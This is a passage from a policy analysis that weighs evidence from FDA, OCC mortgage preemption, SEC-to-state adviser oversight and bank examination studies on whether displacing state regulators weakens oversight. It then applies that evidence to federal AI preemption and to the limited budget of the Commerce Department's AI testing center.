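The device center's output held up better than one would expect from these losses. The center authorized 124 novel devices in 2025, up from 120 the year before, even though submissions rose from 20,727 to 21,780, according to MedTech Dive. It also issued 59 warning letters and posted 110 recall notices, both more than in 2024. A former official in the device inspectorate said total medical product inspections had stayed about the same, though inspectors made fewer trips abroad. In October 2025 the center's director said it was on track to meet the review goals tied to the fees that device makers pay (Al-Faruque 2025, *Tarver*).

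This is good evidence against judging oversight by headcount alone. But most of these figures measure how much work the FDA completed, not how well. Lawyers for device companies told MedTech Dive that the agency's letters about problems with an application had become less detailed, and that new reviewers sometimes abandoned positions their predecessors had taken. The former inspectorate official thought investigators were making up for missing colleagues by working longer hours, and might burn out. Patients have no way of noticing that nobody checked a recall, whereas companies notice a poor review because it delays their product.

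Rebuilding the FDA's staff will take time. The department told MedTech Dive in early 2026 that the agency was hiring more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators, but on March 25 the federal jobs website listed only 13 FDA openings. By November the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). A former device official estimated that a new reviewer needs two to three years of training, so people who start in late 2026 may not be fully trained until 2028 or 2029.

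Device makers have kept their protection from lawsuits throughout. That protection depends on a device's approval, which may be decades old, so it does not change when the FDA loses the staff who would watch for problems afterward.

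## What national banks did after state lending laws were displaced

The device studies measured the effect of removing the threat of lawsuits. The closest test of removing state regulation comes from mortgages. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, exempted them from most state laws on mortgage terms and claimed sole power to supervise them. Independent mortgage companies in the same states still had to obey the state laws. Many of the loans both groups made over the next three years went bad, so researchers could check whether the exempt lenders had become more reckless than the others.

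The OCC is an imperfect comparison for a thinly staffed federal regulator because it was a large agency and displaced the state laws itself, without a new act of Congress.

### The state laws and the OCC's two rules

By the 1990s states had limited room to regulate mortgages. Congress had overridden their caps on mortgage interest rates in 1980 and many of their limits on adjustable-rate loans in 1982. It did not pass federal safeguards against predatory lending (loans on terms that exploit the borrower) until 1994, and it set the price thresholds so high that by 2005 the safeguards covered fewer than 1% of refinancing and home improvement loans (White, Reid and colleagues, 2011, *The Impact of State Anti-Predatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis*).

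North Carolina passed its own law in 1999. It restricted loans with fees above 5% of the loan amount (the federal threshold was 8%) and barred lenders from making such loans without considering whether the borrower could repay. For mortgages under $150,000, it also banned prepayment penalties, which are fees for paying off a loan early that can trap a borrower in an expensive loan. By the end of 2007, 30 states and the District of Columbia had some law on subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with weak credit, though several states had only copied the federal statute.

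The state laws seem to have changed lending, as the first premise requires. White and colleagues compared 1.2 million loans across states and found that the laws were associated with a 13% reduction in prepayment penalties. They also found a lower risk of default, but that result varied with which loans they included and how they classified the laws.

The OCC's preemption rule freed national banks from state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" their federal powers. It listed many of these laws, including those on loan terms, escrow accounts, disclosures and lender licenses. State laws on contracts, injuries, crime and discrimination still applied. In *Testimony of John D. Hawke, Jr* (2004), the head of the OCC stressed that the rule also created two national standards. A bank could not make a consumer loan based mainly on what it could recover by seizing the collateral, and it could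 not treat borrowers unfairly or deceive them. These standards protected borrowers even in states with no predatory-lending law.

In a companion rule, the OCC concluded that state officials could not sue a national bank to make it obey a state law, even one that still applied to it. The OCC relied on its "visitorial powers" under the National Bank Act, meaning its authority to inspect and supervise national banks. State officials could ask a court whether a law applied, but the OCC would decide whether to enforce it.

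Both rules also covered operating subsidiaries, which are companies that national banks control and through which they often made mortgages. State officials had long accepted that they could not examine national banks, but many states licensed and examined the subsidiaries. *Testimony of Gavin M. Gee* (2004), which Idaho's director of finance gave on behalf of the state bank supervisors, reported that more than 20 subsidiaries, including Wells Fargo Home Mortgage, planned to give up their state licenses.

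### Examiners and enforcement around 2003

The OCC had more examiners per institution than the states did. Hawke told the Senate that the agency had nearly 1,700 examiners in the field for about 2,100 national banks, or one for every 1.2 banks. The states reported 2,308 examiners for about 113,000 businesses, including pawnshops and funeral parlors, or one for every 49 businesses. Even if the state examiners had covered only the roughly 6,000 commercial banks on their list, each would have had 2.6 banks.

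The gap is harder to measure for consumer protection. Just over 100 OCC examiners worked only on compliance, while hundreds of others combined that work with checking whether banks were financially sound. Another 40 employees in Houston handled customer complaints, and Gee cited a study that put their workload at 921 complaints each per year. The OCC's figure of 2,100 banks leaves out subsidiaries, and Gee pointed out that the agency did not know how many there were. For the states, Gee said only that "hundreds of employees" handled complaints. Nobody gave a national count of state staff who worked on consumer protection in lending, so these figures do not settle the second premise.

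Gee's own department in Idaho, where the OCC had no office, had only five people investigating complaints about mortgage brokers, mortgage lenders and finance companies. Over three years the department carried out 618 routine examinations of these businesses, took 178 enforcement actions and returned more than $3.5 million to consumers.

But little of this work concerned national banks. Idaho investigated them or their subsidiaries 33 times in those three years and other lenders 274 times. Its mortgage licensing law already exempted banks' wholly owned subsidiaries. Connecticut recovered about $371,000 from national banks and their subsidiaries between 2001 and 2003, mostly by getting them to correct overcharges and billing errors. The state's banking department said it often had no power to enforce state statutes against them. The OCC's rules therefore ended only a modest amount of existing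 enforcement, although most state officials GAO contacted for a 2006 report said the rules had limited what they could do for consumers.

The states stood to lose more authority if other lenders became subsidiaries of national banks. In 2002 all 50 states reached a $484 million settlement with Household International, a large mortgage and consumer finance company, over unfair and deceptive practices. By 2004 its parent company, HSBC, was planning to take a national bank charter, which would have allowed it to make Household a subsidiary exempt from state lending laws. HSBC said it would keep Household under state license, but the exemption gave it a reason to give up that license.

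The OCC rarely punished banks publicly for how they treated borrowers. Wilmarth, a law professor who had advised state regulators, counted only seven banks that had faced public OCC action over abusive or predatory lending since June 2000 (*Testimony of Arthur E. Wilmarth, Jr*, 2004). All were credit card banks or community banks. He also searched ten years of the agency's public orders and found none in which it accused one of the nine biggest national banks of breaking consumer protection law. In its biggest case, the OCC won more than $300 million for customers of Providian National Bank, but a California prosecutor had started the investigation.

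Wilmarth suspected a conflict of interest because fees from national banks paid for nearly all of the OCC's budget, the largest banks paid the most, and a bank that disliked its treatment could switch to a state charter. Hawke replied that examiners could find and fix problems through routine supervision, and that there was "scant evidence" of predatory lending by national banks. State attorneys general had similarly told a court that the abuses were mostly in companies that did not take deposits. But they later warned the OCC that most major subprime lenders now belonged to bank holding companies.

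The OCC had plenty of staff and legal power but seldom used them publicly against large banks. The mortgage case is therefore a better test of preemption under a reluctant federal regulator than under a small one.

### *Watters* and *Cuomo*

The Supreme Court reviewed the OCC's claim to sole supervision in two cases. The first began when Wachovia Mortgage became an operating subsidiary of Wachovia Bank in 2003 and gave up its Michigan registration. Michigan's regulator, Linda Watters, told the company it could no longer make mortgage loans in the state. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), the Court ruled 5 to 3 that the OCC's exclusive visitorial powers extend to a national bank's mortgage business even when a subsidiary runs it, so Michigan could not license or inspect the company.

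In 2005 New York's attorney general asked several national banks for lending data to find out whether they were discriminating against minority borrowers. New York's fair-lending law still applied to those banks, but the OCC argued that only it could enforce the law. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held 5 to 4 that a state can sue a national bank to enforce a state law that federal law has not displaced. But the attorney general could not demand the banks' records on his own authority, because that would be supervision. He would have to sue and get the records under the court's rules.

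*Cuomo* shows that a state can lose its rules and its power to sue separately. New York had kept its fair-lending law but could not enforce it against national banks until the Court ruled. The decision gave states back the right to sue, but they had no predatory-lending law to sue under if the OCC had displaced their limits on loan terms. It also came too late to affect the housing boom.

### National banks against independent lenders

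*The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010; journal version 2012) is the main study of the 2004 rules. It followed about 1.1 million mortgages that lenders made between 2002 and 2006 and then sold to investors. About 23% defaulted, meaning the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008.

Ding and colleagues compared national banks with independent mortgage companies before and after the preemption rule took effect in February 2004, separating states with strong predatory-lending laws from states without them. They adjusted for borrowers' credit scores, debts and home equity, and for local house prices and unemployment.

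Ding and colleagues measured the results in odds, the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. Among fixed-rate refinance loans that national banks made in 2002 and 2003, 8.21% defaulted in states without strong laws (odds of about 0.089), compared with 2.79% in states with strong laws (odds of about 0.029). The odds ratio was therefore roughly 0.32, but much of that gap came from differences in borrowers and housing markets. Adjusting for those differences gave an odds ratio of 0.653, which means that before preemption the odds of default were about 35% lower in states with strong laws.

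For loans from 2005 and 2006, the national banks' odds ratio rose to 0.786. Their advantage in states with strong laws had shrunk. Independent lenders in those states, measured against the same group of national bank loans, hardly changed, going from 1.001 to 1.003. The estimated effect of preemption is the banks' change divided by the independents' change:

(0.786 ÷ 0.653) ÷ (1.003 ÷ 1.001) ≈ 1.20

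The odds of default on the banks' loans rose about 20% relative to the independents' loans. A loan with a 10% chance of default would then have an 11.8% chance.

The other types of loan showed no such rise.

| Type of loan | Share of sample | Change for 2004 loans | Change for 2005–06 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate refinance | 17% | +20% | +20% |
| Adjustable-rate refinance | 31% | +1% | 0% |
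| Fixed-rate purchase | 13% | +2% | −10% |
| Adjustable-rate purchase | 38% | −23% | −31% |

Ding and colleagues suggest that preemption had no visible effect on purchase loans because most state laws mainly restricted refinancing, and North Carolina's covered only refinancing. This is plausible, but it raises a problem for the study. If the state laws barely affected purchase loans, the performance of those loans should have changed similarly for both groups of lenders. Instead, the independents' adjustable-rate purchase loans worsened much more than the banks'. Something other than preemption widened the gap between the groups, and by more than the 20% that the study attributes to preemption in fixed-rate refinancing. If the same factor affected refinancing, the 20% estimate could be too low or too high.

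Another weakness of the formula is that it would pick up any nationwide change in the gap between banks and independents. It measures both against national banks in states without strong laws, so that group cancels out, leaving a comparison only within states that had strong laws. For adjustable-rate refinance loans, the study's figures allow a fuller comparison that subtracts the change in the gap in states without strong laws. By that measure, the banks' relative odds of default rose 22% for 2004 loans and did not rise for 2005–06 loans. The near-zero result for adjustable-rate refinance loans is therefore less firm than the table suggests, at least for 2004.

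The sample also leaves out loans that banks kept on their own books and loans that ended before December 2006, including early defaults. The study gives no margin of error for the 20% figure. The study is reasonable evidence that preemption made some refinance loans riskier, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Riskier terms, and how competitors responded

The evidence on loan terms is more consistent. In states with strong laws, 11% of the national banks' fixed-rate refinance loans from 2002 and 2003 had at least one risky feature, such as a prepayment penalty or interest-only payments. By 2005–06 the share was 29%. Independent lenders used such features far more often, but their use grew more slowly. The banks' odds of including a risky feature rose 17–27% relative to the independents' odds, for both fixed-rate and adjustable-rate refinance loans. These figures don't adjust for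 differences between borrowers.

*Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015; published in *Management Science* in 2019) used a different comparison, between national banks in states with predatory-lending laws and national banks in states without them. After the OCC's ruling freed national banks from those laws, the banks in states that had them made significantly more loans with prepayment penalties than the banks in other states. This is close to a direct test of the fourth premise, because state laws had restricted those penalties and the banks used them more once the restrictions no longer applied.

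Competitors responded as well. In counties where OCC-regulated lenders had a larger share of the market, other lenders made more adjustable-rate and interest-only loans, and more loans that let borrowers delay repayment. State predatory-lending laws did not restrict these terms, so a lender that could not match a national bank's prepayment penalties could still compete by taking these risks.

The 20% estimate comes from comparing national banks with independent lenders, which Ding and colleagues treated as unaffected by preemption. If preemption pushed the independents toward riskier loans too, the estimate understates the total effect. The independents' response also means that exempting some companies from state law can weaken protection for customers of companies that still have to obey it.

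### The OCC's defense and other explanations

National banks' loans defaulted less often than independent lenders' loans throughout the period. Among fixed-rate refinance loans from 2005–06 in states with strong laws, 8.7% of the banks' loans defaulted, compared with 14.4% of the independents'. The banks' loans also defaulted less often in every other category after adjustment for borrower and market risk. This fits the OCC's claim that its examiners kept banks out of the worst lending. But the examiners were also there before 2004, so their work doesn't explain why the banks lost part of their advantage in fixed-rate refinancing.

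The OCC also argued that complying with dozens of different state laws was expensive, especially for smaller banks that operated in several states. Whalen, an OCC economist, tested this in *The Wealth Effects of OCC Preemption Announcements* (2004) using the stock prices of 118 bank holding companies. Whalen found no strong evidence that, as a group, companies dominated by national banks benefited from the announcements. The gains were larger for small companies with banks in several states, which is consistent with the OCC's argument. But stock prices reflect only what investors expected at the time, and Whalen noted that investors may have known little about banks' subprime lending.

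Another explanation is that lenders changed owners or charters. National banks bought independent mortgage companies during the boom, and JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters after the OCC's ruling. If a bank buys a company that makes riskier loans, the average risk of the bank's loans rises even though neither business has changed how it lends. This counts as an effect of preemption if the company joined a national bank to escape state law, as state officials feared, but not if it sold itself because housing was booming.

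In states with predatory-lending laws, exempt lenders' share of high-cost loans rose from 16% in 2004 to 46% in 2007, according to Ding and colleagues. Those figures include federal savings institutions, which another agency had exempted in 1996. The share may have risen partly because independent lenders went out of business as the subprime market collapsed.

The default evidence doesn't support calling the preemption of state mortgage laws "a key contributor to the mortgage crisis", as the Conference of State Bank Supervisors did in *Executive Orders 14219 and 14267*, a 2025 letter to the OCC. The clearest increase is in national banks' fixed-rate refinance loans, which made up about 7% of the loans in the study across all states and years.

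### Weaker rules or thinner enforcement

The OCC displaced state lending rules and state enforcement at the same time, so before-and-after comparisons tend to mix the effects of the two. Prepayment penalties give the clearest evidence of what losing the rules did. Once the OCC had preempted a state's ban, national banks could legally charge the penalty, so adding OCC examiners would not have turned up violations.

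Di Maggio and colleagues compared national banks with other national banks. Both groups lost whatever state supervision their subsidiaries had been under, so the difference between them mostly reflects the loss of the predatory-lending laws. Ding and colleagues compared national banks with independents, which remained subject to both state laws and state examiners, so their estimate combines the effects of losing the laws and losing the supervision.

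States without strong laws offer a rough test of the effect of enforcement alone, because the OCC's rules removed state supervision there but few restrictions on loan terms. If losing that supervision had made national banks careless, their loans should have become worse relative to the independents'. Before preemption, the odds of default on adjustable-rate refinance loans in those states were 1.20 times as high for the independents as for the banks. The ratio was 1.45 for loans from 2004 and 1.20 again for 2005–06, so the banks' loans did not become relatively worse. This is only one type of loan, and states without strong laws may not have supervised lenders closely before preemption. Still, the mortgage data provide much stronger evidence that weaker rules changed lending than that thinner enforcement did.

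*Cuomo* restored state lawsuits in 2009 without restoring the displaced rules, which might have allowed a cleaner test. But the subprime market had already collapsed, leaving little risky lending for those lawsuits to deter.

### The Dodd-Frank Act and *Cantero*

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, narrowed the OCC's power to preempt state laws. Under the act, federal banking law displaces a state consumer finance law only if the state law discriminates against national banks, "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers, or conflicts with another federal statute. The OCC must make these decisions case by case and support them with substantial evidence. Congress ended preemption for operating subsidiaries, which undid *Watters*, and confirmed the right to sue that states had won in *Cuomo*. It also let state attorneys general enforce some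 federal consumer rules against national banks.

The act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to write national rules and examine the largest banks. This bears on the third premise because Congress did build new federal capacity, but only after more than six years and a financial crisis. States regained some of their authority, but their officials still cannot examine national banks.

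The OCC dropped the phrase "obstruct, impair, or condition" in 2011 but kept most of its list of displaced state laws. In June 2025 it refused the state supervisors' request to rescind its preemption rules, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Rejects Calls to Roll Back Preemption Rules* (2025).

The Supreme Court applied the Dodd-Frank standard in *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024). New York requires banks to pay at least 2% interest on mortgage escrow accounts, which hold borrowers' money for taxes and insurance. Bank of America paid none, and a federal appeals court held that federal law displaced the requirement because the requirement would control how the bank used its powers. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling and told the lower court to assess how much the state law interfered with the bank by comparing it with the laws in the Court's earlier cases. Because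 that assessment depends on the burden on the bank, evidence that the OCC supervises banks poorly does not help a state defend its law.

The OCC has since tried to settle the escrow question itself by proposing two rules in December 2025 aimed at the pending lawsuits, according to *Can OCC State Banking Law Preemption Survive The Courts?* (Taxy, Bonici and Hurh, 2026). Critics accused it of reviving the approach that Congress had curtailed after the crisis, according to *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court* (Sanneh, 2026). *Ten states sue to protect mortgage escrow interest payments* (Once, 2026) reports that ten states sued in August 2026 to block the OCC's escrow rules, which threaten the interest paid to homeowners in 14 states.

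## Cases where the federal regulator did better than the states

The mortgage case is better evidence about losing state rules than about losing state enforcers. In two other finance cases, federal and state officials applied the same rules to similar firms, which makes it easier to compare their enforcement. The federal officials did better in both, so these cases are the strongest evidence against the claim that displacing the states weakens oversight.

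### Investment advisers who moved from the SEC to the states

Investment advisers manage clients' money or recommend investments, and the law requires them to put the client's interests first. Under a 1996 statute, the SEC oversaw firms that managed more than $25 million and the states oversaw smaller ones. The Dodd-Frank Act raised the threshold to $100 million, which moved about 2,000 midsize firms to the states in 2012, nearly the reverse of preemption. Congress wanted the SEC to concentrate on hedge funds and other private funds. It did not change the advisers' legal duties.

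State regulators had lobbied for the change. In *The IA Switch* (2013), their association, the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), argued that local officials know the advisers and their clients, work near them and often answer to voters. All 50 states had agreed to share resources if some struggled with the extra work.

The SEC's examination record helped the states' case. The agency examined 18% of its advisers in 2004 but only 9% in 2010, when 460 employees did this work, according to PLANADVISER's *SEC Publishes Report about RIA Oversight*. In *Examining Investment Advisers*, SEC commissioner Walter (2013) put the rate at 8% a year and estimated that a fifth of the advisers registered for more than three years had never been examined. Official figures for the states are harder to find. A compliance company claimed that states examined advisers every four years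 and the SEC about once a decade, according to InvestmentNews' *Majority of RIAs should move under state regulation*. ThinkAdvisor (2013) reported that 44 state and Canadian provincial regulators had supplied data on 1,130 examinations in six months, more than the SEC's 1,083 in all of 2010, though the totals cover different numbers of firms.

*Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar 2019) found that advisers behaved worse under state oversight than under the SEC, even though the states examined them more often. This suggests that the frequency of examinations was not what mattered most. The study followed 89,752 people who worked for 6,772 advisory firms between 2009 and 2014. Of these firms, 2,089 moved to state oversight and 4,683 stayed with the SEC. All of them managed less than $1 billion, which kept the two groups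 reasonably similar. The study recorded whether a client had filed a complaint against each person in each year, then used difference-in-differences to compare the two groups before and after January 2012.

In an average year, 1.07% of these advisers received at least one complaint. After the transfer, the rate at transferred firms rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to other firms, or 30 to 40% of the average rate. Complaints were falling across the whole sample as the 2008 financial crisis receded, from 1.69% of advisers in 2009 to 0.68% in 2014, so part of the relative rise may be because complaints fell more slowly at the transferred firms.

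In *Discussion of "Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct"*, the finance professor Reuter (2018) called the increase "a large fraction of a small fraction". He was commenting on an earlier draft with a larger estimate, and he recommended dropping firms that managed more than $300 million because they were too different from the transferred firms. In the published version, the increase persists without those larger firms. It also persists when the transferred firms are compared only with midsize firms in New York and Wyoming, which stayed with the SEC because New York did not examine advisers and Wyoming did not regulate them.

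The additional complaints included serious ones. Those alleging at least $100,000 in damages rose to 55% above their usual rate, and complaints that advisers had breached their duty to clients also rose. Allegations of fraud did not clearly increase, which suggests that advisers became more careless or self-interested rather than criminal.

### Complaints rose most where the states had the least money

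Complaints can rise without advice getting worse. A helpful state regulator might encourage people to complain, or clients might watch their advisers more closely once the SEC stops overseeing them. Charoenwong and colleagues tested these explanations by looking at where complaints rose.

| Transferred advisers | Estimated rise in yearly complaint rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| State regulator's budget was higher in 2012 than in 2009 | 0.09 |
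| State regulator's budget was not higher | 0.67 |
| State regulator paid its adviser staff more than $70,000 on average | 0.14 |
| State regulator paid $70,000 or less | 0.67 |
| Office was within 50 miles of the state regulator | 0.05 |
| Office was farther away | 0.66 |
| Fewer than 75% of clients were below the wealth and income levels for "accredited" investors | 0.01 |
| At least 75% of clients were below those levels | 0.71 |

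The simplest explanation for the increase in complaints is that some advisers took advantage of weaker oversight, as the fourth premise predicts. The increase was concentrated among advisers who had received complaints before. It was not largest in well-funded states or near the regulator's office, as it should have been if good regulators had been prompting the complaints. Nor was it largest among wealthier clients, as it should have been if clients had started monitoring their advisers, since wealthier clients were more likely to know about the transfer.

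Complaints also rose less where the state had more staff per advisory firm. The staffing figures are from 1999, so later hiring in response to bad advisers could not distort the result. Well-funded regulators may differ from poorly funded ones in other ways that affect complaints. But staff, pay and budgets all show the same pattern, and Reuter was inclined to accept that resources mattered.

On average, states did not raise their regulators' budgets when the new firms arrived. The firms paid registration fees, but state governments, which were short of money at the time, decided how much of that money the regulator received. Even so, the number of licenses that brokers and advisers lost through state action rose 27% in 2012, partly because of the transfer, according to NASAA's *States Report Increased Withdrawals of Licenses of Unscrupulous Brokers, Investment Advisers* (2013). But Charoenwong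 and colleagues found no clear increase in disciplinary action against transferred advisers compared with those who stayed. They also found weak evidence that a complaint became less likely to lead to such action.

This study is therefore evidence against the second premise, that the federal agency has less capacity than the states, but not against the idea that capacity matters. The states took on more work without more money, and oversight suffered most where they were weakest. An AI statute that displaced the states without funding a federal office would put that office in a similar position.

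The SEC's success is still evidence against judging a regulator by its coverage. It examined fewer than one in ten advisers each year, yet appears to have deterred more misconduct than the average state. According to Walter, it also had software for picking out risky firms, examiners who had worked in the industry and an enforcement division that could take up serious cases. A small regulator with these advantages might also do better than its examination rate suggests. But the SEC had 460 people just for examining advisers, whereas the Commerce Department's AI testing center has $10 million a year for all its work.

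The study has other limits as a guide to AI. The states had not overseen midsize advisers for about 15 years, so they were new to these firms. The comparison group is an imperfect control because the transfer also changed the SEC's workload. Losing midsize firms could have helped the SEC supervise the rest, but its new private fund work may have offset that. By Walter's figures, the number of SEC-registered advisers fell from 11,600 to 10,600 while the assets they managed rose from $44 trillion to nearly $54 trillion. The study also did not test what happens when a firm with two enforcers loses one, because the transfer replaced one main regulator with another.

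### Banks that federal and state examiners take turns to rate

Since the mid-1990s, a state agency and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months. The schedule is set in advance, so banks can't choose the easier examiner, and federal examiners also visit banks that aren't in trouble. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 based on its capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market risk.

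*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, which signals at least moderate concern. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades. Ratings tended to worsen after a federal examination and partly recover after a state one. The gap between federal and state ratings was largest for management, the part of the rating that probably leaves the most to an examiner's judgment.

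When it was the federal examiners' turn, the banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns, though the changes were modest. They did not slow their lending, which is evidence against the concern that tougher federal supervision would deprive local businesses of credit.

Agarwal and colleagues found that local unemployment best explained why state examiners were more lenient than federal ones. A state official who makes a bank write off loans during a recession may worry about local jobs, and the gap between state and federal ratings widened in bad times. State agencies with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that examiners went easy on banks they hoped would hire them.

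The Conference of State Bank Supervisors objected to a 2012 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* in a letter to the researchers (CSBS, 2012). It pointed out that federal and state examiners often work together and discuss a rating before either agency issues it. This description is fair, but cooperation should make the two agencies' ratings more alike, so it doesn't explain the gap. The supervisors also argued that a harsher rating isn't necessarily more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues partly answer this with evidence that states with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and that banks with a larger gap between their state and federal ratings were more likely to get into severe trouble later. However, a weak local economy could cause both lenient ratings and failures. The researchers wrote in 2013 that the inconsistency makes regulation less effective, but wrote only that it "may"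 do so in the abstract of the 2014 version.

The letter's best point concerned the largest banks, which these data leave out. Federal supervisors never classed any of the largest banks taxpayers rescued in the financial crisis as a "problem" bank. In November 2008, the OCC was close to having to shut Citigroup's national banks because they were running out of cash. Yet it rated liquidity at 3, and the head of the OCC explained that the rating anticipated the rescue then under discussion. Federal examiners were tougher than the states on small and medium-sized banks, but that doesn't mean they were tough enough on the largest ones.

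The bank study also provides some support for having two regulators. Before the rotation began, federal and state agencies both oversaw a bank in each period. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision under the rotation was more lenient than when the tougher regulator examined the bank every time. This finding supports keeping a strict federal examiner at work, but it doesn't suggest that removing the state examiner would have made the federal one stricter.

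### The case for one federal AI regulator

Supporters of federal AI preemption often argue that companies should not have to follow many different sets of rules. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, recounts several such appeals. President Trump called in November 2025 for "one Federal Standard" instead of a patchwork of 50 state regimes. Senator Marsha Blackburn gave the same reason for a draft bill in March 2026, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan called for "one national standard" in June.

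A company that must report the same incident to several governments in different formats wastes effort, and small companies are hurt most. But a shared form can fix this without putting one regulator in charge. Investment advisers use the same registration form, Form ADV, whether they register with the SEC or a state, and regulators can look up the filings in a common database. The state frontier AI laws already accept equivalent federal standards for some duties. A shared form does not help when two states impose incompatible design requirements on a product, so the argument for preemption is stronger for technical design rules than for reports. Even a company that would benefit from uniformity may not want broad preemption. Anthropic, for example, argued that courts should read preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favor of state authority, according to Jung.

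One argument for a federal regulator is that few people can evaluate an advanced AI model. If fifty states competed for them, each would probably end up with too few, while one federal office could compare every major developer's models and notice a danger that appears in several of them. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell have proposed something similar in their Future of AI Innovation Act. It would make the Commerce Department's testing center, which the bill calls the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the hub of federal work on AI and have it help other agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung thinks the act could let federal agencies occupy the whole field and displace state law by implication. That seems doubtful, because the practices would be voluntary and courts have usually looked for binding federal action.

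The federal government can pool experts without taking authority away from the states. The SEC shared its knowledge of midsize advisers with state officials, held weekly calls with them before the deadline and joined them on some examinations. The Commerce Department's center could also give its test results to state enforcers. Such cooperation has limits, since complaints rose in the adviser case despite the SEC's help and the states' agreement to support one another. A state still needs people who can use what the federal experts send. But a federal office also needs enough experts to pool, and preempting state laws does not add to its staff.

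Access to classified information gives the federal government an advantage that states can't easily match. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, an evaluator may have to compare its answers with secret information. State officials generally can't see that information, and giving it to many state offices would increase the risk of a leak. This is a good reason to leave such tests to the federal government, but a weak one for displacing the rest of state oversight, because an official doesn't need secret information to check whether a company published its safety plan or reported an incident on time. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when the regulator falls behind. The FDA's hidden injury reports caused this kind of problem, though they weren't classified.

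States may also protect local employers. The bank study is the best evidence for this, and its finding could apply to California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters and pay taxes. A governor might hesitate to punish a company that could move its jobs elsewhere. But California was the first state to put a frontier AI law into effect, so a large local industry does not always prevent regulation. States supervise the banks they charter, whereas New York and Illinois can apply their AI laws to companies based in California and have less reason to protect them. Those states may be too harsh, since much of the economic harm would fall on another state. Federal officials may also be lenient with a few AI developers if they come to see them as essential to the economy or national security, as federal supervisors were with the largest banks before 2008.

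Finally, the fifty states will not all make the same effort. When Congress transferred the midsize advisers to the states, one state had no system for regulating them and another did not conduct examinations. Elsewhere, the quality of oversight depended partly on the regulator's budget and how far away its office was. A single federal agency could give everyone the same protection, though that protection could be equally poor everywhere.

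Uneven effort among states does the most harm when states replace the federal regulator, as they did for midsize advisers. A client in a state with a weak regulator could not rely on a stronger one in a neighboring state. If states may instead add to a federal minimum, residents of an inactive state still have the federal protection. One active state may also protect people elsewhere, because a developer that fixes a dangerous model to satisfy California will probably sell the safer version across the country. This spillover is weaker for harms that depend on how a local business uses AI, and it requires at least one state with the staff and will to enforce its law.

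## The staff, money and powers of today's AI regulators

The main federal office is small, and its budget is public. Public accounts of the California, New York and Illinois laws describe the duties, deadlines and fines in detail but rarely mention how many people will enforce them. The second premise, that the federal agency has less capacity than the states it would displace, therefore can't be tested by comparing staff and budgets, though legal powers are easier to compare.

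### CAISSI's budget and headcount

The Commerce Department set up its AI testing center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more attention to national security and foreign AI. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards.

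Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The center also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which brought its 2026 budget to about $15 million, according to IFP, a think tank that wants the center to have more money. ABC News put the $10 million at about an eighth of the budget of the center's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's funding at almost six times the center's. The two ratios are roughly consistent, because Transformer's includes the loan. The loan covered only the period up to September 2026, so the $10 million figure is probably the better guide to the center's position now.

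The center's headcount is unknown. Transformer reported only that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, a $10 million budget would pay for about 29 people and a $15 million budget for about 43, if the center spent nothing on computing or contractors. The number could be higher if many employees are junior or paid by other agencies, but the budget suggests a few dozen people rather than hundreds.

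Those few dozen people may be very skilled. Transformer describes the center's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington and mentions Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and now heads the center's AI safety work. The center can also borrow expertise. It leads a taskforce of specialists from the Defense and Energy departments, the National Security Agency and other bodies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In October 2026 Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks that it developed through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But borrowed specialists have other jobs and may not be free when several companies release models in the same month.

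In May 2026, IFP estimated how much funding the center would need to do the work assigned to it by the administration's AI Action Plan. A minimal version, able to run basic tests for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, would cost $26 million a year. A version that could do everything the plan assigns it would cost $84 million. These are an advocate's estimates, but the administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to IFP's minimum. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

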